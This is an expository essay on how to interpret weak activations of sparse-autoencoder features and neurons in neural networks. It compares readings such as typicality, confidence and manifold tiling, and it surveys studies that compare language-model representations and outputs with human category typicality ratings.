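Researchers usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it most. If robins activate it most, almost any account of a "bird feature" fits, so the weaker activations are more informative. Weak activation on penguins and ostriches would suggest that the feature tracks how typical a bird is. Weak activation on feathers and nests would suggest that it tracks association with birds, and weak activation on passages with nothing in common would suggest either noise or a wrong label.

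### Labels based on the strongest inputs

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) was an early study of weaker activations as well as the strongest ones. It examined CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text. Goh and colleagues found neurons for particular people and had human labellers sort images from different levels of activation. A Donald Trump neuron responds to photographs and drawings of him and to images of his name. It also responds more weakly to Mike Pence, his first vice-president, and *Multimodal Neurons* treats this weak response as part of how CLIP represents Pence. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* mentions a similar weak response to Steve Bannon, who also worked closely with Trump.

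The weak response to Pence can count as low typicality only under a broader label, such as "Trump's circle", with Trump as the best example and Pence as a lesser one. Under the label "Trump", Pence is not an example at all, and a clear photograph of him leaves no doubt about who he is. The activations are the same under both labels, so we can't tell from them which one is right.

The best-known SAE feature raises the same problem. In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs on its model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that responds strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. *Literature Review*, a blog summary of that work, adds that the feature also responds weakly to associated ideas such as tourism. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* criticises the label, comparing it to calling water "the drowning liquid". Anthropic had a language model grade how well the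 label fitted the texts that activated the feature, and by that measure the median text was "irrelevant" to the bridge.

The post also objects that Anthropic sampled texts from evenly spaced intervals of activation strength instead of by decile. This choice can greatly change what a feature appears to represent. Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 passages, with strengths up to 10, and 900 of those strengths are below 2. If a researcher draws equally from five intervals of equal width, only a fifth of the sample comes from the weakest interval, which holds nine tenths of the passages. If the researcher instead ranks the passages by strength and draws equally from each tenth, nine tenths of the sample comes from that interval. The same feature could look like a bridge feature in the first sample and a miscellany in the second, even though both samples are accurate.

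Researchers could ignore the weak activations, but a commenter under the same post objected that other features may be built from them. If a feature is the sum of the bridge feature and a positive-sentiment feature, the labels explain it when the bridge feature is strongly active, but not when both inputs are weak. The person who replied accepted this as a limitation and suggested pretending that features only switch on at about half their maximum activation.

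### Forcing activations to 0 or 1

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, removed the weak range by giving every active feature a strength of 1. They were concerned that uninterpretable information might be hidden in the exact strength of each active SAE feature. SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a feature could represent one thing when it is strong and another when it is weak. A feature with only one active strength can't do this. It resembles a concept in the classical view, where every input is either a member or not and all members count equally.

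Their method keeps the k highest activations for each token (a word or part of a word), then sets the positive ones to 1 and everything else to 0. They applied it mainly to transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. The language models were SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B, with 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

To measure interpretability, Quirke and colleagues sampled 100 features from each of four layers. The language model Llama 3.1 wrote a description of each feature based on 40 passages drawn from all ten deciles of activation. It then used the description to judge which of 100 passages activated the feature; half did, and the rest were random passages that did not. Because the activating passages also came from all ten deciles, a description that fitted only the strongest inputs would score badly.

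In the smaller model, the binary features matched or beat ordinary ones in every layer and for every k when each feature counted equally. When Quirke and colleagues weighted the scores by how often each feature fires, the binary features often did worse. A few of them fired extremely often. The most frequent had no recognisable theme and was active on more than half of all tokens, whereas no ordinary feature was active on more than 10%.

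Weighting features by how often they fire can reverse a result. Suppose nine features score 0.9 and fire on 1% of tokens each, while a tenth scores 0.5 and fires on 50%. The plain average is 0.86, but the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.56 because the tenth feature accounts for most of the firing.

Quirke and colleagues think that the information usually held in weak activations had moved into these frequent features. They suspect, but say they cannot prove, that no method can fully remove polysemanticity, a unit's tendency to respond to unrelated things. Their results fit this less well for the larger model, where the binary features stayed ahead even after weighting, by 0.801 to 0.658 on one test and 0.702 to 0.670 on another. That comparison comes from a single training run, so it is only a reason to doubt that the effect holds at every model size.

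Binary features also reconstructed the network's activations less accurately, and substituting them into the network made its predictions worse. So graded strengths contain information that the network uses. But that information may not be in the weak range, because making features binary also removes the differences among strong activations.

In the top seven deciles of its activation, one ordinary feature fires inside Python docstrings, which are plain-text explanations of what a piece of code does. In the lower deciles, it fires in many contexts unrelated to code. If activation strength measured typicality, the lower deciles should have contained unusual docstrings or comments in other programming languages. Quirke and colleagues chose this feature as an example of polysemanticity, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

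Binary features can also have unclear boundaries. One had perfect scores and an explanation based on the verb "search", yet it stayed inactive on some occurrences of "search" and "searching". The test did not detect this because it used random inactive passages, which rarely mention searching.

### Atypical members or noise

The docstring feature's weak activations look like noise, but activations that seem unrelated under one label can form a sensible group under another. Several examples come from late 2026, when some researchers returned to studying neurons. Most researchers had turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to a hopeless mix of inputs. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

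In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire recalls that score and argues that neurons are mostly understandable. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

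These percentages depend on how weak an activation one includes. According to Cammarata, weak activations are mostly for things related to a neuron's main subject. A Trump neuron responds weakly to "Make America Great Again" hats and people connected to him, and a Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period.

When a Titanic feature activates weakly on steam engines, the activation reflects an association rather than noise or typicality, since a steam engine is related to the ship but isn't an example of it. On theory-theory, this relation can be part of the concept because the engines explain how the ship moved. But texts about the Titanic also often mention steam engines, so a network that learned only which words occur together would show the same weak activations.

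Other activations look unrelated until someone finds what they have in common. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". The analysis tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports Cammarata's explanation that a neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars because it detected a V shape that the two share.

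Sometimes the common element is the neuron's effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, though an automatic description of when it activates does not mention John. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled at Anthropic, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, but a neuron could still serve unrelated purposes on different occasions.

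These examples parallel the objection by psychologists Murphy and Medin that similarity alone does not explain why a category is coherent. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) cite this objection in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They therefore define neurons by their computational functions and treat the similarity of the activating texts as secondary. A common function is still much less than a theory, since "John" connects the program and the Gospel without explaining anything about either.

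Cammarata also describes how a neuron's range can grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each addition resembled something the neuron already responded to, though the last has little in common with the first. An exemplar model allows a category to grow like this because a new item can join by resembling one unusual member. In a pure prototype model, the item would have to resemble the category's average. Cammarata reports the same kind of growth wherever he has looked, but his essay is explicitly informal. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center believes that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

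Tigges and colleagues tested how much weak activations matter to the network. For each input, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, and that stronger activations are easier to describe. Using written descriptions of neurons, they could compose texts that activated those neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These texts are probably caricatures, which should activate a feature most strongly according to its formula.

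inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with the same limit of 2.9% on the rise in loss. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family had to keep 37.9% of its neurons active on each token, and the largest 21.5%. The share fell with size, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. The single figure from Qwen is therefore not typical of all models.

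Both experiments also rank neurons against one another on the same token, so the safer conclusion is that a network can do without many small contributions, whatever they mean. The results do not show that the lower half of every neuron's range is unnecessary, because a neuron near the bottom of its own range can still be among the strongest on that token.

### Rival readings of activation strength

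A weak activation does not necessarily indicate an atypical member of a category, even when it is not noise. Activation strength can plausibly be interpreted in at least five ways, each of which leads to a different prediction.

| Strength as | Meaning of a weak activation | Observation that would support it over the others |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality | The input is a poor example | In the same sentence, a penguin gives a weaker response than a robin, though both are clearly birds |
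| Confidence | The evidence is poor | A blurred robin gives a weaker response than a sharp one, while a sharp penguin matches a sharp robin |
| Intensity | There is little of the property | The response rises steadily from irritation to anger to rage, with each equally easy to recognise |
| Salience in context | The property is present but unimportant | The same robin gives a weaker response when the passage is mainly about a lawsuit |
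| Nearness to a point on a curve | The input has a neighbouring value | As the response falls, a feature for the neighbouring value responds more |

Confidence that something is a bird is easy to mistake for typicality, because unusual birds are often harder to recognise. Penguins help to separate the two because they are certainly birds but not typical ones. If a feature responds weakly to penguins but more strongly once the text adds "which is a bird", the weak response probably reflected missing evidence. If the response stays low, typicality becomes a more plausible explanation.

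Anger varies in intensity, from irritation to rage, and so do brightness and politeness, but intensity hardly applies to *bird*. For concepts that vary in intensity, typicality and intensity predict different things, since an ordinary outburst is a more typical case of anger than a murderous rage, but a less intense one. They predict the same thing for the concepts that Hampton describes as involving an ideal, such as *bully*.

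A neuron's effect on the rest of the network partly supports the intensity reading. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the network's running activation vector. At half the activation, later layers receive half as much of the same vector. So if Pence activates a Trump neuron weakly, the network adds a small amount of whatever it adds for Trump. But this describes only the neuron's output, and the activation could still be weak because of low typicality, poor evidence or anything else in the table.

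Salience can also mean either importance for reconstructing an image's activation vector or importance for classifying the image. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Beyond Interpretability*, using SAEs trained on CLIP's image encoder. Strengthening all the active features raised classification accuracy by at most 4.12 percentage points, while using labelled neighbouring images to choose which features to strengthen raised it by up to 21.44. Some of the larger gain may come from the labels themselves, but the difference fits their conclusion that a feature can be prominent in the reconstruction without being useful for the category. For example, a strong activation could reflect a striking background behind the bird.

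A sixth possibility is interference between features whose directions overlap, which may not look random. If the penguin passage weakly activates a bird feature only because it strongly activates an overlapping ice feature, the bird feature's weak activation should track the ice feature's activation across all kinds of text, including text about glaciers. Checking this requires only the two features' weights and activations.

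### Features as tiles on a curve

The last row of the table reflects a finding about what features represent, from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026). Bhalla and colleagues put different dates, temperatures, colours and other values into fixed sentences and recorded the activation vectors in one layer of Llama3.1-8B. The vectors for days of the week lay around a loop, with neighbouring days close together. Those for colours formed a curved surface organised by hue and lightness. Mathematicians call such smooth curves and surfaces manifolds, although Bhalla and colleagues admit that applying the word to real networks is partly a hope.

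An SAE can only use straight directions to rebuild a curve. In what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small fixed group of features is active for every day on the loop, and their combined strengths give the position. In shattering, each feature covers a separate part of the loop, so almost none are active together. Dilution lies between the two, with many redundant features covering overlapping parts. Bhalla and colleagues use the term "tiling" for both shattering and dilution.

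Tiling may seem impossible for a feature whose activation has no maximum, but a curve can supply one. Suppose the seven days lie evenly around a circle with a radius of 10, and a feature's direction points at Wednesday. With weights of length 1 and a bias of −5, its activation is:

f = max(0, r × cos(θ) − 5)

Here r is the vector's length and θ is its angle from Wednesday. Wednesday gives 5, Tuesday and Thursday, each about 51 degrees away, give 1.23, and the other days give 0. The response peaks at Wednesday and falls on both sides because all seven vectors have the same length.

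The Wednesday feature activates at 1.23 on Thursday, but that does not make Thursday an atypical Wednesday. The feature would also activate at 1.23 on a fainter Wednesday whose vector had length 6.23 and pointed in exactly the right direction. We therefore can't tell a faint Wednesday from a full-strength Thursday using this feature alone. A Thursday feature would let us distinguish them, since it would give 5 for the real Thursday and 0 for the faint Wednesday.

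To see which arrangement occurs in practice, Bhalla and colleagues built 48 artificial manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, and trained SAEs on mixtures of them. The SAEs captured the manifolds best when they could use about four features per input. With fewer, they tended to shatter the manifolds, and with more, they diluted them. Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on Llama3.1-8B and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction of each manifold well beyond the number of dimensions it occupied, which indicates dilution.

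The SAE features for years had smooth, overlapping response curves, like neurons in the brain that each prefer a certain range of values. But many did not cover a single stretch of time. Most SAEs had features for the decade and features for the last digit of the year, which became active once every ten years. A feature that responds to 1967, 1977 and 1987 has no central year with weaker responses on either side. It behaves more like one of Rosch and Mervis's attributes, which several members of a category share.

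### Tiles, prototypes and exemplars

A tile for Wednesday resembles a prototype in that it has a best-matching point and responds less as inputs move away from it. The prototype model does badly for *day of the week* as a whole, because the average of seven points around a circle is the centre, where there is no day. All seven days are equally far from the centre, and every tile gives 0 there.

Exemplar theory fits this shape better, since it compares an item with several points and needs no centre. But a tile is not a stored instance, because the Wednesday feature responds to many occurrences of the word and none of them has to be at the feature's peak. Tiles are closest to the intermediate models that Zubek and Kuncheva discuss, in which a category has a few representative points.

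The number of points depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. Quirke and colleagues note that as a dictionary grows without limit, it approaches having a separate feature for every input in the data, which would look like pure exemplar theory. A small dictionary with only one feature for all the days would look more like prototype theory. We would learn little about the language model from either result, because the model is the same in both cases and its own representation may be a continuous curve without separate points. Anyone who claims that a network uses prototypes or exemplars because of its SAE features should therefore check whether the result holds at other dictionary sizes.

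Some networks divide a continuous property among several of their own neurons, so tiling is not always a product of the SAE. InceptionV1, an older image model, has neurons that respond to curved lines at different orientations. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found in *Structuring Sparsity* that these neurons all read from one continuous manifold of curves.

Fel and colleagues also replaced the SAE's single directions with blocks of several directions. The length of the vector within a block measures how strongly a concept is present, and its position identifies the concept's value. In the example above, the length would be 10 for Thursday and 6.23 for the faint Wednesday, and the angle would identify the day. On artificial data, blocks recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of individual manifolds, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. For concepts that form curves, blocks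 are a better starting point for measuring intensity or typicality than the strength of one tile.

Bhalla and colleagues found a way to look for tiles without knowing the concept in advance. They fitted a statistical model to which features are active together, allowing for how often each one fires. Features that tile separate parts of a manifold are active together less often than their frequencies would predict. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurement. Comparing the features' directions did not work, because tiles on distant parts of a curve can point in quite different directions.

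This method offers a practical test of the nearness reading. If penguins activate a bird feature weakly because they lie elsewhere on a surface of birds, other features should activate more strongly there, and those features should tend not to be active together with the first. Low typicality alone would not require this pattern. *Bird* may well combine the two structures, with songbirds, seabirds and flightless birds in different regions and better and worse examples in each.

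Researchers disagree about how much this changes. Bhalla and colleagues want to treat geometric objects as the basic units of a network, and warn that a single feature can suggest a meaning that isn't there. A note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a smaller problem, because most existing methods would need little change if features have several dimensions but still combine by addition.

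### Random networks as a control

All these observations depend on people or language models finding patterns in activations, which they can do even in networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of statistical tests. The paper points out that SAEs and several other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks.

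Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the test for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some copies had their trained weights, while others had random weights in all layers or in all but the input and output embeddings. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector. For each SAE, they sampled 100 features, had a language model write explanations, and tested whether a language model given an explanation in a separate prompt could tell correctly highlighted tokens from incorrectly highlighted ones.

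In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Random weights can preserve patterns already in the text, so a feature may respond reliably to a certain word even if the network has learned nothing about it.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In random networks, features mostly continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. A feature that responds to *robin*, *sparrow* and *penguin* is therefore better evidence of learning than one that responds only to *robin*, even if both have excellent explanations.

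A random network could still appear to track typicality. If a tokenizer splits *blackbird* and *bluebird* into pieces that include "bird", a feature for that piece will respond to them and not to *penguin*. People also rate penguins as less typical birds, so the feature's activation would correlate positively with typicality only because of spelling. Any study of typicality in features therefore needs a random network for comparison, preferably one that keeps the trained embeddings, since these already contain some learned similarities between words.

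### A direct test of typicality

The most direct evidence would come from correlating one feature's activation strength with people's typicality ratings. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) comes close to this design. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues matched SAE features from two image models with attributes that people had assigned to pictures, such as a striped belly on a bird. They also made pairs of images that differ in one attribute and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected.

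Klotz and colleagues first reduced every activation to active or inactive, as Bolik and colleagues did with words. Klotz and colleagues did this to penalise features that use different strengths for different concepts. Their scores can therefore show whether a feature detects an attribute, but not whether a stronger activation means a better example.

Klotz and colleagues' method has two safeguards that a typicality study should adopt. They subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, because larger dictionaries have more features and some will match an attribute by luck. They also use the image pairs to change one thing at a time, because a feature may respond to something that merely accompanies an attribute, such as the background.

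A study could start with categories that have published ratings, such as Rosch's birds, fruit and furniture. The researchers would choose a feature for each category using half of the items and test it on the other half, so that they could not just pick the feature with the best correlation. They would put every item into the same set of sentences, half of which state the item's category. Using the same sentences would keep salience steady, and comparing the sentences that state the category with those that don't would reveal low confidence.

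The test items should include near misses, such as bats for *bird*, and unrelated items, such as bricks. For SAE features, the researchers should record the value before the cut-off. They should also control for word frequency, since *robin* is more common than *cassowary* and a network may represent common words more strongly.

If a feature's activation strength measures typicality, it should correlate with typicality ratings among birds even when every sentence states that the item is a bird. The correlation should persist across SAEs of different sizes and disappear in networks with random weights. This result would fit both the stored average of prototype theory and the stored examples of exemplar theory, but it would rule out that weak activations are only noise.

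## Comparing network representations with human typicality ratings

Most published comparisons with human typicality ratings use a word's whole activation vector, the set of features active on it, or the network's output, rather than a single feature. Vectors and feature sets usually match the ratings poorly, while outputs match them moderately.

### Similarity to the category's name

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with three classic sets of ratings: Rosch's from 1973 and 1975, and McCloskey and Glucksberg's from 1978. Together, these cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. Most of the models were decoders, such as the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, which learn to predict the next word. A few were encoders, such as BERT, which process the text on both sides of a word. Shani and colleagues also included Word2Vec and GloVe,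 two older methods that give every word a single fixed vector.

For each item, they took the input embedding, which is the word's vector before the network processes any context, and the activation vectors from later layers when the word appears in "This is a ...". When a model split a word into several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors.

They first tested whether the models group items as people do. They used the k-means algorithm to sort the vectors into as many clusters as there are human categories, then scored how well the clusters matched those categories, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The models' best layers scored about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

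Shani and colleagues report an average of about 0.45 for input embeddings, but this doesn't match their detailed results, in which BERT-large scores between 0.16 and 0.27 and most decoders score below 0.1. Bolik and colleagues repeated the test with a similar algorithm and got roughly 0.1 for input embeddings and 0.30 to 0.49 for the best layers. So language models do separate birds from furniture, though perhaps less cleanly than the 0.45 average suggests, and mainly after processing the word in a sentence.

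For typicality, Shani and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each item and its category's name, such as *robin* and *bird*. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it ignores their lengths. They then correlated the resulting ranking with the human one. BERT-large's input embeddings reached 0.38 on the 48 items from 1973, but most models stayed below 0.2. These are some of the results for the 552 items from Rosch's 1975 study:

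| Model | Input embeddings | Layer that clusters best |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.349 | (no layers) |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| BERT-large | 0.275 | 0.148 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.161 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.099 | 0.138 |
| Phi-2 | 0.044 | 0.142 |

According to Shani and colleagues, the layers that separate categories best match human typicality ratings systematically less well. This would fit neural collapse, in which the representations of a class's members become more alike. The correlation with human ratings does drop sharply in BERT-large and the CLIP encoders. But among the 30 models with both figures for these 552 items, it fell in 15, rose in 13 and stayed the same in two. The trade-off looks real for the models that started with the highest correlations, but doubtful for the rest.

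Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. They scored each grouping of the items by adding two quantities: how much information an item's group gives about which item it is, and how widely the items in a group spread around its centre. Lower totals are better, and the models' clusters had lower totals than the human categories. But the models' clusters came from k-means, which chooses clusters to keep that spread small, so they would score better than almost any grouping that people had made for other reasons. The result is therefore weak evidence about how either people or models store concepts.

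### What a low correlation rules out

Shani and colleagues seem to pool all the categories in a data set when they compute the typicality correlations. For the 552 items, the smallest correlation they mark as significant is 0.084 and the largest they leave unmarked is 0.082. The significance threshold for a single correlation over 552 items lies between these two values.

Pooling items from different categories can hide the typicality gradient within each category. Suppose three birds have similarities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 to *bird*, and three pieces of furniture have similarities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 to *furniture*, each listed from most to least typical. The rank correlation between similarity and typicality is 1 within each category. If both categories have the same three typicality ratings, the correlation over all six items is only 0.48, because every bird has a higher similarity score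 than every piece of furniture.

Pooling can't be the whole explanation, though. Bolik and colleagues calculated the correlation for each category separately and still found weak values scattered around zero. Some scatter is unavoidable with so few items. For a category of 25, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.2 in either direction. But a strong gradient in most categories should still have been visible.

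A more serious problem is the comparison with the category's name. Shani and colleagues describe this measure in their main text, but their appendix captions describe similarity to a centroid. The numbers probably measure similarity to the name, because the worked example in the main text uses *robin* and *bird*, and Bolik and colleagues' follow-up also uses the name.

If a network's typicality scores measure closeness to the category name, a low correlation with human ratings refutes neither prototype theory nor exemplar theory. Prototype theory predicts that typical birds are close to a summary of birds, and exemplar theory predicts that they are close to many stored birds. Neither predicts that they are close to the word *bird*. In people, the name may be a fair substitute for the prototype, since it was near the middle of Rosch and Mervis's map of similarity judgements. In a language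 model, the name's position also depends on how people use the word, including in phrases such as "bird flu" and "early bird".

In an invented two-dimensional example, the vectors are (5, 1) for *robin*, (4, 0) for *sparrow*, (3, 4) for *penguin* and (2, 6) for the word *bird*. The average of the vectors for the three birds is (4, 1.67).

| Item | Cosine with the average bird | Cosine with the word *bird* | First dimension alone |
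|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.98 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Sparrow | 0.92 | 0.32 | 4 |
| Penguin | 0.86 | 0.95 | 3 |

The penguin ranks last by closeness to the average, as people would rank it. It also ranks last on an exemplar-style measure that adds up each item's cosine similarities to all three birds. It ranks first by closeness to the name, so a researcher with only that column would report that the network gets typicality wrong. Shani and colleagues say they are not deciding between the theories.

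*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) covers ten moral categories, a virtue and a vice for each of five moral foundations. For each category, it averages the activation vectors of the actions that people rated most typical, then correlates every action's closeness to this average with its typicality rating. The correlation was on average 0.10 higher for vices than for virtues, and it was higher for vices in 95.7% of the combinations of model and foundation. This design suits prototype theory much better than one without an average, but it is partly circular. Actions that help to form an average lie closer to it for that reason alone, so if the most typical actions are also test items, part of the correlation is guaranteed. Averaging all members, or testing only actions left out of the average, would avoid this.

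### Overlap of active features

Bolik and colleagues hoped that SAE features would come closer to human concepts than whole vectors do, because people can interpret many of the features individually. For each pair of words, they divided the number of features active on both by the number active on either. They applied this measure to Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

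The correlations with typicality were near zero across models, layers and types of SAE, with only a few exceptions, such as the category *crime*. The same feature sets still contained information about category boundaries. In the smallest Gemma model, clustering items by these features worked almost as well as clustering them by whole vectors, with a best score of 0.46 against 0.47. In Llama 3.1 8B the gap was wider, at 0.30 against 0.43.

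Because the method ignores activation strength, it can miss a typicality gradient. Suppose *bird* activates a feather feature at 5 and a flight feature at 4. *Robin* activates them at 5 and 4, plus a garden feature at 1. *Penguin* activates them at 0.5 each, plus an ice feature at 6. *Robin* and *penguin* each share two of three features with *bird*, so both score 0.67. A weighted version adds up the smaller of the two strengths for each feature and divides by the sum of the larger ones. It gives 9/10 = 0.9 for *robin* and 1/15 ≈ 0.07 for *penguin*.

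Restoring the strengths might not be enough, however, because whole vectors contain all the graded information and their cosine similarity to the category's name did little better. The rankings from feature sets also correlated strongly with those from whole vectors in the same layer. Comparing items with the category's name may be making both methods less accurate.

Bolik and colleagues found that these feature sets were unstable when they added adjectives to nouns. Typically, 20% to 60% of the features active on a noun such as *shovel* were no longer active on it in a longer phrase such as "yellow shovel". This share rose with each adjective, fastest for the first two, and was often higher in deeper layers. In artificial data that they made by adding known directions together, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept the original features. So SAEs don't have to lose the original features, except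 for top-k SAEs, where every new feature displaces an old one.

Bolik and colleagues then checked the values before the cut-off. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active earlier in the network. On the noun, around 80% of these had ended up near zero, and few were strongly negative. These figures don't measure how far the features fell. A feature that drops from 0.1 to 0 and one that drops from 5 to 0 both count as lost, although only the second has changed much.

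Two familiar explanations don't seem sufficient. Bolik and colleagues doubt that interference between overlapping directions can account for so many losses. Specific features, such as one for a certain kind of garden tool, could also take over from more general ones, but SAEs designed to reduce this problem lost features at similar rates.

Expecting no features to disappear assumes that they track category membership. If a shovel feature tracks typicality instead, it should activate slightly less for a yellow shovel, which is probably a less typical shovel. A modest drop in activation would support the typicality account, while no activation at all would suggest that the feature's label is wrong. The recorded activation strengths could distinguish these cases, which the on/off count can't do.

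### Typicality in language model outputs

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, tested models such as BERT and GPT-2 on 565 items from Rosch's ten categories. They gave each model a phrase such as "A robin is a" and recorded the probability of the category word, in this case "bird". The log probabilities correlated with Rosch's typicality ratings at between 0.24 and 0.41, and larger models mostly did better. But a baseline that uses only the frequencies of word sequences up to five words long came close to several of the smaller networks. Part of the effect therefore requires only a record of which words follow which, without anything like a concept of birds.

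Misra and colleagues' second test is harder to explain this way. Psychologists had found that people extend a new fact about robins to all birds more readily than a new fact about penguins. Misra and colleagues gave the models premises with invented words, such as "Robins can dax", and measured the probability of "All birds can dax". Models tend to repeat phrases they have just processed, so the researchers also tested scrambled premises and conclusions about unrelated categories, then statistically removed both influences. The adjusted scores still correlated with typicality at 0.27 to 0.45. The five-word baseline gives every item the same score here because the premise is too far back for it to use.

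In *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023) checked whether such results depend on one particular network. They made 50 variants of each model by randomly switching off about a tenth of its neurons. The correlation between typicality and the category's probability remained in nearly every category, though overall it was weaker than in the unaltered models.

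The strength of the effect varied by category. In BERT, it was larger for categories whose items appear more often in the training data, with a correlation of 0.7 across the ten categories. Without *tool* and *toy*, which Roberts and colleagues regard as anomalies, the correlation was 0.98. The second figure is hard to trust because it excludes two of the ten categories, but the first already suggests that a model needs plenty of text about a category before its outputs show typicality.

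The variants of BERT and similar models also disagreed more about less typical items. Their lower probabilities for penguins may therefore partly reflect low confidence, which is one of the competing interpretations of a weak activation. The variants of models that predict the next word instead disagreed less about atypical items.

Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, studied narrower categories in Italian. They asked 365 people to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and drinking glasses, and measured typicality by how readily people named each kind. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to two sentences of the form "X is a type of Y", one with the most readily named kind and one with the least readily named.

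The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, favoured the more typical kind 73% of the time in categories where people had named five kinds or fewer, and 61% of the time where they had named more than ten. In the larger categories, some smaller models scored below the 50% expected from guessing. But when the models produced their own lists, their five most available kinds overlapped with people's by at most 24%.

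Asking a chatbot directly seems to work even better. Pedrotti and colleagues report that in 2024 Heyman and Heyman found correlations of 0.60 to 0.64 between ChatGPT's typicality ratings and people's. But ChatGPT's training text may have included published ratings, so it could have repeated some of them from memory. The Italian lists avoid this problem because Pedrotti and colleagues had not released them before testing the models.

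### Why outputs and vectors disagree

The gap varies by kind of model. On Rosch's 1975 ratings, the correlation between typicality and similarity to the category name is 0.349 for Word2Vec and 0.275 for BERT-large, both within the range that Misra and colleagues found for outputs. The gap is clearest in decoders. GPT-2 was among the models whose outputs correlated with typicality at 0.24 or more, but in Shani and colleagues' results, the vectors of GPT-2 Medium reach only 0.063 at the input and 0.109 in the layer that clusters best.

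One reason is that outputs and cosine similarity use different parts of a vector. To score a possible next word, a language model takes the dot product of its final vector with that word's direction, so any part of the vector at right angles to that direction has no effect. Cosine similarity between two whole vectors depends on all their components. In the invented example above, the first dimension alone ranks robin, sparrow and penguin correctly. An output that depended only on this dimension would reflect typicality, even though similarity to the name puts the penguin first.

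A feature also responds to a single direction, so weak correlations between whole vectors and human ratings don't show whether a bird feature tracks typicality.

The vectors also come from different places in the text. After "A robin is a", the next word is likely to be a category, and a decoder predicts it from the vector at that point. In "This is a robin", the decoder processes *robin* without any sign that its category will matter. Information about typicality might appear only when the category is relevant, so researchers could record vectors both on the noun and just before the category word.

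Word frequency is a plausible confound because people may find common items more typical. Roberts and colleagues found no correlation between the typicality of Rosch's items and their frequency in BERT's training data, and a correlation of only −0.08 between frequency and BERT's output probabilities. Frequency is therefore unlikely to explain BERT's outputs, though other models have different training data. It could still distort the cosine results, because many category names are common words and cosine similarity has problems with high-frequency words. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues described these problems in the 2022 paper that supplied the frequency counts.

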